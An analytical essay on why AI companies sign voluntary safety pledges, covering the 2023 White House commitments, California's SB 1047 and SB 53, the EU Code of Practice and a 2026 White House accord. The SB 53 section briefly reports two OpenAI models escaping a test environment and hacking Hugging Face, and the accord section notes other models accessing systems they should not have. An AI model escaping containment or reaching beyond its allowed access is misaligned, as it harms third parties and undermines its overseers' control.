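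How quickly the burden of signing would grow depends on what that phrase means. If it means the frontier of July 2023, the pledge covers every later model stronger than GPT-4, which before long would include most of the leading developers' new flagship models. If the frontier moves with each release, the pledge covers only a model that takes the lead, and a company that always stayed slightly behind could sign and never be required to have a model tested by outsiders. The text lists GPT-4 and other models of the time as examples, which supports the first reading but does not confirm it.

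The September version compares a new model with the signing company's own best. That change would have made little difference for OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was at the frontier. For a smaller developer such as Cohere, it brings the next flagship model into scope even if that model is well behind GPT-4. The companies that joined in September therefore accepted a scope clause that was more demanding for them than July's, though the added phrase about what is relevant to a model's "capabilities and use case" partly offset this.

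The commitments were to end once similar regulations came into force, so a company that expected a law soon could expect to keep them only briefly. If no law came, they had no end date, although the company had stated only an intention. The clause does not name a country, so a signatory could argue that the EU's rules for general-purpose models had ended its American commitments.

The threat of enforcement added little to the burden of signing. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said the government would "use every lever" it had, but Michigan Public (2023) reported that there was no exact outline of how it could hold the companies accountable. Apart from bad publicity, the main risk was legal action for deceptive business practices, which Davis Wright Tremaine had identified.

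### What the companies said they were already doing

The companies presented the pledge as a continuation of their existing work. Google described its adversarial testing, security framework and 2018 AI principles, and said it was committed to "continuing this work". In *Moving AI governance forward*, OpenAI promised to "continue to pilot and refine" its governance practices. In *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), Microsoft wrote of "expanding" its practices and of a programme seven years in the making. Yakov Bart, another of the Northeastern academics, concluded that the agreement appeared "to merely endorse the existing initiatives" of the companies.

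A company has a reason to describe a new promise as something it already does, since this makes it look like a leader. A company's statement that it tests its models also doesn't show how thoroughly it tests them. White House officials had every reason to present the pledge as an achievement, so their concession to CNN that some of the companies had already put some of the commitments into practice is stronger evidence than the companies' own claims. The officials also argued that the pledge as a whole would raise standards.

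Microsoft also made promises beyond the common text. It committed to writing a safety plan before training any highly capable model and to publishing a transparency report every year. These promises are better evidence about Microsoft than its signature is, because a company that only wanted to appear on the list did not need to make them. But they are still promises, and a company that wants to impress officials might make them too.

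### What compliance with an easy promise shows

Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. One group observed that states mostly comply with their treaties even though enforcement is rare, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to make. If they mostly choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, high compliance shows only that the treaties were easy to keep.

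Their illustration is a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals improve school orchestras. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds about the same low number in both. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with less time to rehearse may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn rather than Mahler, and she didn't account for the difficulty of the music.

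Downs and colleagues call the corresponding property of a treaty its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, two states begin with tariffs of 100%. The threat of suspending cooperation for two periods can sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even the threat of suspending it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

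AI companies resemble the states in this argument because they helped choose their own promises. The White House and the companies negotiated the text over the months after the chief executives visited in May 2023. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told CNN that his side had pressed to make it "as robust as possible". But a company could refuse to sign a voluntary text it found too demanding, and without enforcement, companies were likely to keep only fairly undemanding promises. If a signatory later scores well against the White House commitments, part of the reason may be that they were easy to meet.

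Measuring an agreement's depth requires guessing what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues suggest basing that guess on either the situation at the time of signing or a projection of the earlier trend. The choice matters for AI. Marking images was new for most companies compared with their practice in July 2023, but much of it was not new compared with the trend, since Microsoft expected to finish its system within months and Google had one on the way. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking by July 2024, but it was still unclear what the commitments had contributed.

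A good reply to the argument from shallow treaties is that a rule that merely records existing practice may become demanding later, when the signatory would like to do less. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala offers evidence for both sides in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000). He notes that for most of their history the whaling treaties set quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so near-perfect compliance meant very little. But he also warns against judging from a "snapshot". After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their economies, and so their pollution, had shrunk. Limits that required no effort during the slump could become very demanding once those economies recovered.

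Similarly, an AI company that tests patiently while it leads the market may want to hurry when a rival is about to release a better model. If it has publicly promised to test, its employees and the press can criticize it for breaking the promise. Signing therefore takes away the company's chance to stop quietly, even if the pledge only describes what it already does.

How much breaking a pledge hurts a company's reputation depends on the pledge's wording. A company that stopped outside testing would plainly be in breach of the White House commitments, but one that tested for a shorter time would not, because the text sets no minimum. In 2024, an OpenAI whistleblower told The Washington Post that the company had rushed the internal testing of GPT-4o, which Transformer's account puts at one week. The complaint made news, and the pledge made it easier to frame the testing as a failure, but a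 week of testing still counts as red-teaming. The argument that signing puts a company's reputation at risk is therefore strongest for precise commitments, and the White House text contains few of them.

### Who was watching

Most people heard about a broader promise than the one the companies had made. The White House's September 2023 fact sheet describes companies committing to test "their AI systems before their release", without mentioning that the detailed text limits this to new models above a certain level. CNN's July report opened with outside testing for new AI systems and clear labels on AI-generated content. Readers had to open a separate document to learn that the testing commitment had this limit or that the labeling commitment excluded written text. Companies could therefore take credit for the broad version while committing only to the narrow one, which raised R, the reputational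 gain, without raising C, the cost.

Business customers were one audience, at least for Microsoft. The company promised to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, and to confirm this in its contracts with customers. It said its internal standard was already closely aligned with the guide. In the same document, it suggested that federal agencies buying AI for critical decisions should deal only with suppliers that had declared they met a minimum standard under the framework. If the government had agreed, competitors would have had to adopt a practice that Microsoft already largely followed in order to make those sales. This evidence concerns Microsoft's additional promises, not the common pledge, but it illustrates how a safety commitment can help a company sell.

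Officials mattered to companies as policymakers too. Shannon Kellogg, a vice-president for public policy at Amazon, said a year later that the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and with governments globally, according to Transformer. Signing gave a company something favorable to discuss with officials. Nonnecke suspected that the companies also wanted to help write the standards by which officials would later judge them.

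The press and outside experts were less impressed. Common Sense Media, a children's online safety group, praised the White House for acting but warned that technology companies often failed to honour such pledges. Its chief executive, James Steyer, spoke of "lip service". Raman Chandrasekar, a research scientist at Northeastern, thought self-regulation was unlikely to work with billions at stake. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts this kind of suspicion when a good deed is both public and rewarded. The reaction suggests that signing earned companies less admiration than the White House ceremony might imply, though it may still have protected them from worse publicity for not signing.

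Companies may also have signed to appeal to employees, because skilled AI researchers can choose where to work and some care a great deal about safety. There is little direct evidence of this. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention recruitment in their July 2023 announcements, but companies would be unlikely to advertise that motive.

### Nvidia, IBM and Apple

If companies signed mainly for reputation, the late signers should have joined when their absence became awkward. Nvidia and IBM were missing from the July 2023 list. Bender guessed at the time that neither was much drawn to the idea that language models were a step towards superhuman intelligence, which she thought lay behind the clause on models copying themselves. Both companies signed less than two months later. This is some evidence against her explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the September commitments cover self-replication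 only where it is relevant.

Waiting until September let Nvidia and IBM see how the press treated the first seven signatories, and a White House official had said in July that the administration would welcome others. The president had met the first group, while the commerce secretary and Zients hosted the second. A company that joins at that stage gains less distinction and mainly avoids looking like a holdout. But this reading holds only if Nvidia and IBM could have signed in July. If the White House first approached them in August, their timing reflects the government's schedule rather than their motives.

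Nvidia had another reason to want good relations with Washington. It earned most of its money from chips, which the pledge hardly touched, while the government was considering tighter controls on exporting them. Fist discussed those controls in the same CNAS commentary. Signing a pledge that pleases officials and requires little of the signer is attractive to a company in that position, whatever it thinks about AI safety. No public evidence establishes that Nvidia reasoned this way, but the signature alone doesn't rule it out.

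The date of Apple's signature barely helps to explain why the company signed. Apple announced Apple Intelligence on 10 June 2024, signed the pledge on 26 July, and released the first features to the general public in October. A company concerned about its reputation would want to sign before its customers began using the product. So would a company concerned about safety, since it was about to put generative AI on millions of phones. A company with neither concern might sign then because the pledge had become relevant to its business.

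Apple's year-long delay counts against the idea that absence alone embarrassed it into signing. Apple also received little ceremony when it signed. The White House announced the signature in a fact sheet that also covered more than 200 federal AI hires and nearly $100 million in funding for public-interest technology. But Apple hardly needs a ceremony to attract coverage.

Late joiners in general may still deserve some suspicion. In a climate programme for US electric utilities, late joiners cut their emissions less than early ones. Three companies with such different businesses are too few to show whether AI pledges follow the same pattern. It would help more to know when the White House first approached each company and what each changed after it signed.

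### Whether investors reward a pledge

Economists can also estimate the net cost of signing from share prices. If investors expect signing to bring a company more than it costs, the company's shares should rise when it announces that it has signed. An event study tests this. Economists use the wider market's movements to predict how the share price would have moved without the announcement, and treat the difference between the predicted and actual movement as the announcement's effect.

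Karen Fisher-Vanden and Karin Thorburn used this method in *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives and shareholder wealth* (2011) to study companies that joined Climate Leaders, a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that asked members to set targets for cutting greenhouse gases. When companies announced that they were joining, their shares fell significantly relative to the market. Investors apparently expected the cuts to cost the companies more than they would gain through reputation, sales and treatment by regulators (B + R + L < C in the signing condition).

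This weakens the assumption that companies sign voluntary pledges because signing is good for business, but it doesn't show that the members of Climate Leaders joined out of concern for the environment. Investors may have misjudged the benefits, or managers may have used shareholders' money to improve their own reputations. The study offers some support for the second explanation, since the fall was larger at companies with weak corporate governance, where shareholders have less control over managers.

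Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn also examined companies that joined Ceres, a network whose members made more general environmental commitments, and found no significant change in their share prices. The White House commitments were loosely worded and narrow in scope, so they seem closer to Ceres than to a programme with emissions targets. If that comparison holds, investors would have seen an AI company's signature as neither a sacrifice nor much of an asset.

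No one appears to have published a comparable study of AI safety pledges, and the White House commitments would be a poor subject for one. Only ten of the sixteen signatories had publicly traded shares, and they signed on three dates, so other news about technology companies on those days would distort the result. The cost of keeping the commitments would also be hard to detect in share prices. Microsoft was worth about $2.5 trillion in July 2023, so a 0.1% movement in its shares, which happens almost every day, amounted to $2.5 billion. The extra testing and watermarking it had promised would have cost far less.

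## Did companies sign to prepare for law or to keep it away?

A company that gains little from customers or the press may still sign a pledge for its legal benefit (L in the signing condition). On the day of signing, a company preparing for a law looks the same as one hoping to prevent it. The two should behave differently once a legislature takes up a real bill.

### How a company weighs a pledge against a law

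Environmental economists worked out much of the logic in the 1990s, when governments were negotiating voluntary agreements with polluters. Segerson and Miceli modelled agreements that companies join because a legislature might otherwise act in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and examined whether such agreements are good or bad for the environment in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). The basic rule is that a company will accept a voluntary cost up to the cost the law would impose on it, multiplied by the probability that the law passes.

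Suppose a law would cost an AI developer $100 million, and the developer thinks it has a 40% chance of passing. The expected cost is $40 million, so if signing a pledge would prevent the law, the developer gains from any pledge that costs less than that. If the law had only a 10% chance of passing, the limit would fall to $10 million, so developers facing a weak threat of law will sign only a weak pledge. And if the pledge would only cut the chance of a law from 40% to 25%, it would be worth at most $15 million to the developer.

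The government makes a similar calculation. If the law would deliver 100 units of safety, a 40% chance of getting it is worth 40 units, so a pledge that delivers more than 40 is an improvement. Both sides can gain if voluntary measures are cheaper than legally required ones, which Segerson and Miceli thought they could be because companies have more freedom in how they comply. If each unit costs $1 million under the law and $0.8 million under the pledge, the developer will accept up to 50 units and the government will insist on at least 40. Where they settle in that range depends on who bargains better.

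Signing to prepare for a law, by contrast, doesn't change the chance that it passes. For example, a pledge might cost $10 million and lead the developer to train the staff and build the tests that the law would later require, cutting the cost of complying from $100 million to $70 million. The developer saves that $30 million only if the law passes, so signing pays off on average when the chance of a law is above one in three. At 40%, the average gain is $2 million.

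Suppose a bill then appears, doubling the chance of a law to 80%. A developer that signed to keep the law away has a strong reason to cite the pledge as proof that the bill is unnecessary. A developer that signed to prepare may not welcome the bill either, since it would still rather pay nothing than $70 million. But it has less to lose than an unprepared rival facing the full $100 million, and its preparation saves money only if the law resembles the pledge. It should therefore put more effort into changing the bill's wording than into defeating it.

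A pledge can prevent a law even if it delivers less than the law would. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models citizens who must pay to organise before they can influence policy, and companies that can discourage them from organising through voluntary restraint. If a strict law would be worth $50 million to the public and a campaign for it would cost $30 million, the campaign is worthwhile. But if companies voluntarily provide $21 million of the benefit, the law would add only $29 million, so nobody campaigns. The public is no worse off, since it gets $21 million without campaigning, compared with $20 million after the cost of a successful campaign. Proof that a company signed to avoid a law would therefore not prove that the pledge did harm, but it would make the signature weak evidence that the company was motivated by safety.

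Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose. They measured that threat by membership in conservation groups, which leaves some doubt about the cause. A place with more conservationists probably also has more customers and employees who dislike pollution, and companies may have been responding to them.

If voluntary pledges prevent a law that would cover a whole industry, companies that didn't sign benefit too, so each company can hope that its rivals will sign instead. Dawson and Segerson (2000) modelled this problem in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, with an emissions tax as the threat, and found that some companies still have reason to take part while the others free-ride. The fact that only part of an industry signed a pledge is therefore no evidence that the signers weren't trying to prevent a law.

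Lyon (2000) offered a rival account in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. Governments may turn to voluntary agreements, which offer modest help and good publicity, because political opposition has made anything stronger impossible. If so, a pledge suggests that no law was coming and that the companies signing it had little to pre-empt. This fits Washington in 2023 fairly well. The White House could collect signatures within a few months, while a statute had to pass a divided Congress. But companies also had to consider possible laws from the European Union and the American states, and California legislators soon introduced a bill.

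### Whether a modest pledge weakens demand for regulation

Pre-emption makes sense as a strategy only if pledges change minds. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. They reached the activists with help from the Audubon conservation society. They found that relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government regulation.

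The result for activists and officials is more surprising, since they should be harder to placate than the average voter. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A company that signs to prevent a law should therefore want all its rivals to sign too, whereas one that signs to look better than them gains most when some stay out. The White House list grew from seven companies to sixteen, which is consistent with signing to prevent a law, although the White House had its own reasons for wanting a long list.

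Malhotra and colleagues show that a pledge can reduce the demand for law, but they don't show that companies sign for that reason. Their experiment also tested responses to environmental programmes, and legislators deciding how to vote on AI, with lobbyists on both sides, may respond differently. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill a year after the White House pledge, so the pledge did not convince it that a law was unnecessary.

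### What investors thought when a climate law came close

If a pledge prepares companies for a law, news that the law is more likely should raise signatories' share prices relative to those of other companies. Ilić and Mollet (2021) tested this in *Voluntary corporate climate initiatives and regulatory threat*, using the US House of Representatives' vote on the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which would have capped carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 just after seven in the evening on Friday 26 June 2009. The stock market was closed, so Monday's prices showed investors' first reaction.

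Two voluntary climate programmes were running at the time. Members of the Chicago Climate Exchange made legally binding promises to cut emissions, traded permits with one another and submitted to independent checks. The exchange was in effect a small private version of the system in the bill. Members of Climate Leaders, the programme that Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn studied, faced no independent checks.

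Ilić and Mollet dropped companies with other important news that week, which left 31 Exchange members and 41 Climate Leaders. Over the two trading days after the vote, the Exchange members' shares beat their predicted performance by 0.92% on average. The Climate Leaders' shares rose by 0.41%, too little to distinguish from chance.

Utilities and producers of basic materials made up about 60% of the Exchange group, so the gain could have reflected those industries' prospects rather than membership. When Ilić and Mollet compared companies with others in the same sector, using 25 sectors, the gain was still 0.82% but only weakly significant. It disappeared when they counted only the first day. About a dozen companies, including IBM, were in both groups, which makes the groups harder to compare.

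The figure may still understate what membership was worth, because the House vote made a law more likely but not certain. If the vote hypothetically raised the chance of a law by 20 percentage points, a gain of 0.8% implies that being prepared for a law that was sure to pass would be worth about 4% of a company's value.

Investors' reactions support the same interpretation. Investors marked down companies that joined Climate Leaders by 1% to 1.5%, depending on how many days one counts, but Ilić and Mollet found no measurable reaction to 20 companies' announcements that they would join the Exchange. They conclude that investors had expected a permit system and thought the Exchange's costs were worth paying as preparation for it. The Exchange's closure also fits the view that companies joined to prepare for a law. Senate Democrats abandoned the bill in July 2010, and in November the Exchange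 announced that it would close, saying that companies had lost interest in trading credits without legislation.

A pledge prepares a company well for law only if it resembles the law that follows. The White House commitments were too loosely worded to prepare companies well for any particular law, whereas the EU Code was written to fit an existing act. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework falls between the two. Two California bills soon tested whether the companies that made that promise were preparing for law or trying to keep it away.

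### SB 1047 and the pledge as an argument against law

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the models that cost the most to train to write and follow a safety and security protocol, take reasonable care against catastrophic harms such as biological weapons, and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them. Companies that had signed the voluntary pledge in Seoul in May 2024 would have recognized much of what the protocol had to cover.

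On 21 August, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill. The company supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier AI safely, but argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. As evidence that the federal government was already acting, it cited the White House commitments, which it said had "reinforced our existing practices". The phrase supports the view that signing required few changes from OpenAI. OpenAI was also using the pledge to argue against a law, as the pre-emption explanation predicts.

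An industry coalition was more explicit in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, which urged legislators to vote no. The coalition called for a national approach to avoid fragmented regulation, "which is why many of our members have signed on" to the White House commitments. This comes close to an admission that companies signed to steer regulation away from the states, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Lobbyists wrote it a year after the first signatures, when that motive suited their argument, and they may not have known the members' actual reasons.

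The bill passed anyway. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and thirteen other business groups, including the trade association TechNet and the state's land title association, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They again cited their members' support for the White House commitments and said they would support "doing something similar" in California the next year, by executive order or by bill.

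Wiener replied to OpenAI that the bill clarified what companies had already promised. He had a point about the safety protocol, but the bill also contained much that no company had promised. The coalition objected that a developer could be liable for harm from a model that someone else had modified, and that operators of large computing clusters would have to collect identifying information about their customers. A company could intend to keep every promise it made in Seoul and still not want to be liable for changes someone else made to its model.

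Such a company could also ask for those parts to be removed, and Anthropic did roughly that. In July 2024 it asked for amendments, mainly to shift the bill from enforcement before any harm towards liability afterwards. In August, after Wiener had accepted many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had signed in Seoul, also said California should probably pass the bill. Google and Meta opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September, mainly because he thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

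Anthropic's conduct is consistent with preparing for regulation, and also with a safety motive. In its letter, OpenAI requested no changes to the California bill's text. It asked the state to leave frontier safety to Washington, where no comparable bill was close to passing.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's offer to count signatures as compliance

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the shutdown requirement and the customer checks and focused on disclosure. The law applies to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), they must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and describe how they protect their models from theft. They generally have 15 days to report serious incidents to the state, or 24 hours if someone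 is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 turned the central Seoul promise into a legal duty. If companies had signed in Seoul to prepare for law, they should have found SB 53 easy to accept, because it was close to what they had prepared for.

Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It said it would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one, and that the bill would require what leading developers already did. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom had signed it, when opposing it would have achieved nothing. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI did not publicly endorse the bill before it became law. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI lobbied against it.

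On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He proposed that California treat a developer as complying with its requirements if the developer had signed a framework like the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code, and it had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluate its models for abilities that matter to national security.

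Lehane's proposal would have let a company satisfy a state law by signing either the Code or a federal agreement. The Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, as Lehane pointed out, and a binding European act backs it. A company that asks not to do the same paperwork twice may have prepared for regulation and want to use that work. The federal route is harder to defend this way, because an agreement to let an agency test models for dangerous abilities does not require a company to publish a safety framework or report incidents to California. Since either route was enough, a company could have chosen the federal one and escaped state requirements that its agreement did not replace.

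Lehane had a reasonable case for federal testing. He argued that national agencies could examine sensitive information and had expertise that a state could not match. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote that state legislatures were considering around 1,000 AI measures that year, and that some could slow innovation without improving safety. Avoiding duplicate rules is a legitimate aim, but it doesn't explain why a federal test should excuse a company from reporting an accident to California.

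The letter is good evidence that OpenAI saw its signatures as useful in bargaining over other laws. It doesn't show that OpenAI signed for that purpose, because a company may find a new use for its signature later. Lehane also suggested that OpenAI might be the first to sign a "California Approach" built on the federal and European standards, so the company was offering another signature in place of a statute.

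### OpenAI's request for a stricter law in 2026

On 21 August 2026, exactly two years after its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post, its global affairs team proposed that the law require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

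Quiroz-Gutierrez sets out several possible motives. OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety standards across the industry. It may also have wanted to show regulators and investors that it had learned from the incident. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, suggested a third possible motive, since expensive rules could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer competitors, but he added that the safeguards might still be necessary.

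SB 53's revenue threshold is a problem for the moat reading. The law covers only companies with revenue of $500 million or more, so the stricter rules would not reach most start-ups unless California lowered the threshold. A year earlier, OpenAI had asked the state to spare small developers, arguing that "large firms can absorb those costs" and early-stage teams often cannot. The rules could still suit OpenAI, because they would fall mainly on its large rivals. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Having already adopted them, it would lose little from a law that made Google and Anthropic do the same.

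A company with a safety motive would want the same thing, because a common rule would ease the competitive pressure that Askell and colleagues described. The request therefore can't be used to distinguish concern about safety from concern about competition. OpenAI may also have been trying to repair its reputation, since the proposed rules address the failure that had embarrassed it, and a LinkedIn post takes little effort. Lobbying for a bill with real penalties, or for a rule that burdened OpenAI more than its rivals, would be better evidence of a safety motive.

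The request counts against the simplest version of pre-emption, in which a company always opposes binding rules. But SB 53 was already law by August 2026, so OpenAI could no longer prevent regulation in California and could only influence its content.

### Does opposing a bill mean opposing all law?

A company may oppose a bill because it is a bad bill, and OpenAI said throughout that it supported federal regulation. That explanation is plausible when a company opposes one bill, but much less so when it opposes two. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of companies that want a well-designed law would oppose any given bill, compared with 90% of companies that want no law at all. If a company is equally likely to be either kind at the start, its opposition to one bill raises the probability that it wants no law from 50% to 75%. Opposition to a second, independent bill raises it to 90%.

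SB 1047 and SB 53 were not independent in this sense. A company that had objected only to SB 1047's liability provisions or customer checks should have found SB 53 acceptable. But OpenAI's main objection was to states regulating frontier models, which both bills did, so its opposition to SB 53 adds less evidence than the calculation suggests. The business coalition could less easily claim to object to state regulation itself, because it had told Newsom that a California bill along the lines of the voluntary commitments would be acceptable.

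In its 2024 letter, OpenAI supported three federal bills. As OpenAI described them, one would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to resources for AI research, and the third would expand education about AI. OpenAI introduced them by saying that lawmakers had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models", but nothing in its description of the three would require a developer to test a model or publish a framework. Supporting them required very little of OpenAI, so it is not evidence that the company would have accepted a federal version of SB 1047. In the same letter, OpenAI accepted that states could make rules on deepfakes and bias in hiring. It therefore did not oppose all AI law, but it had not yet backed a binding rule on the subject of its own safety pledges.

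Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is a more favourable sign. But Anthropic had already published a safety framework in 2023, and a company gives up little by supporting a bill that its existing practice nearly satisfies.

### The White House accord of 2026

OpenAI had always said that frontier rules belonged at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developer intends) during training and deployment, and make sure that the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team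 should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should assess them independently, and an independent committee of the board should oversee all of this.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Trump's adviser David Sacks differed, at least in tone, on how much the accord had accomplished. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety.

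The timing fits the model of Maxwell and colleagues, in which companies restrain themselves when the threat of regulation grows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models accessed systems they should not have, and public demand for rules was likely to increase. The accord also included monitoring during training, which OpenAI had asked California to make compulsory less than six weeks earlier. A company that preferred a voluntary substitute for such a rule could now point to the accord.

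But Lyon's account fits at least as well. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules, so the companies faced a modest threat of federal regulation, and a voluntary agreement may have been the most the administration would consider. The president was also asking the companies to sign, which gave them an obvious reason to do so apart from any legislation.

The administration had already retreated from a stricter measure that year. A draft executive order from May 2026 would have required companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it but delayed after the industry and Sacks objected, according to an adviser quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days, and the administration made few other substantive changes. According to officials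 cited in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, he acted after senior aides persuaded him that he could not put off a framework indefinitely.

This episode weakens the claim that the industry objects only to regulation by states, because this federal rule concerned national security and still drew pushback. It does not establish what any particular signatory wanted, because Sacks is a venture capitalist, not a developer, and the two accounts do not name the companies that objected.

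The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December its signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. The White House statement, reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits each company, by 31 December 2026, to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. On board oversight, the companies will only "aim" to have an independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

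These dates make the accord easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023, which had no deadlines. An outsider will be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have not agreed on when the auditors must finish their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any audit is complete.

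## What do refusals and partial signatures reveal?

When nearly every company signs a pledge, a refusal reveals more than a signature does, unless the company had a legal reason for refusing that was unrelated to safety. Meta openly refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI signed only part of it.

### What signing the Code changes

Companies can choose whether to make the White House and Seoul pledges. Under the EU AI Act, however, every provider of a general-purpose model in Europe has legal duties whether or not it signs the Code. Signing affects only how the provider shows that it meets those duties.

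Signatories have an accepted way to show compliance, while companies that don't sign can expect more questions from the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these models. The Commission explains that the AI Office will know less about how these companies comply. Non-signatories must report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the law, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

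A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages only for the duties that chapter covers. Signatories can also revisit their decision, since they may withdraw, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite them to sign any new version.

The fines are large enough to matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $165 billion, so its maximum fine would have been about $4.9 billion. Ignoring a request for information can bring a fine of up to 1% of turnover.

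Because the law applies either way, the decision to sign depends on fairly small differences in cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer must spend €50 million to meet the Act's duties. Its lawyers think the Code would add €5 million of work that the Act doesn't require, while staying out would add €8 million for explanations and extra requests. The developer would pay €55 million if it signed and €58 million if it didn't, so it signs. A second developer faces the same figures, except that its lawyers put the extra work at €20 million. It stays out and pays €58 million instead of €70 million, which is €3 million more than the developer that signed spends on compliance.

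The €50 million is the same whether or not a company signs, so it doesn't affect the decision. Most of the safety benefit is also the same either way, because the law requires everyone to take the main precautions. The Code is therefore a better test than the earlier pledges of how a company judges its legal position, but decisions to sign or refuse it are weaker evidence of safety motives than they might seem.

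This reasoning assumes that companies intend to obey the Act. A company that planned to do less than the law requires might avoid the Code, because specific promises would make its failures easier to identify. It would then face closer scrutiny, but in July 2025 that threat was fairly weak. The AI Office could not impose fines for another year, and Christoph describes the unit responsible for the most powerful models as small. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

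### Why did Meta refuse?

Meta had signed pledges in Washington and Seoul before it refused the Code. Meta's Joel Kaplan complained of legal uncertainties and of measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Kroet reported. He added that Europe's over-reach would slow the development of frontier AI there and hold back European companies that wanted to build on it.

Meta had plenty of warning about what the Code would contain. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts drafted it over three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

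A company that signs two pledges without legal force and then declines one with legal force may have signed the first two because doing so carried little risk, or it may care about safety but consider the legal risk of the third too great. Meta's stated reasons, its competitors' decisions and its later conduct help distinguish between these explanations.

#### Legal uncertainty

The Commission promotes the Code as a source of legal certainty, but Kaplan's complaint is easier to understand if the Code demands more than the Act. Signing would then turn optional measures into ones that the regulator checks.

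Meta had also complained about regulatory uncertainty in Europe before it refused to sign. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) describes a 2024 letter in which Meta and other companies, such as Spotify, SAP and Ericsson, criticised "inconsistent regulatory decision-making". Meta argued that it could not tell which data it was allowed to use for training. Its complaint is more credible because it had been making it for a year than if it had first raised it on the day it refused to sign.

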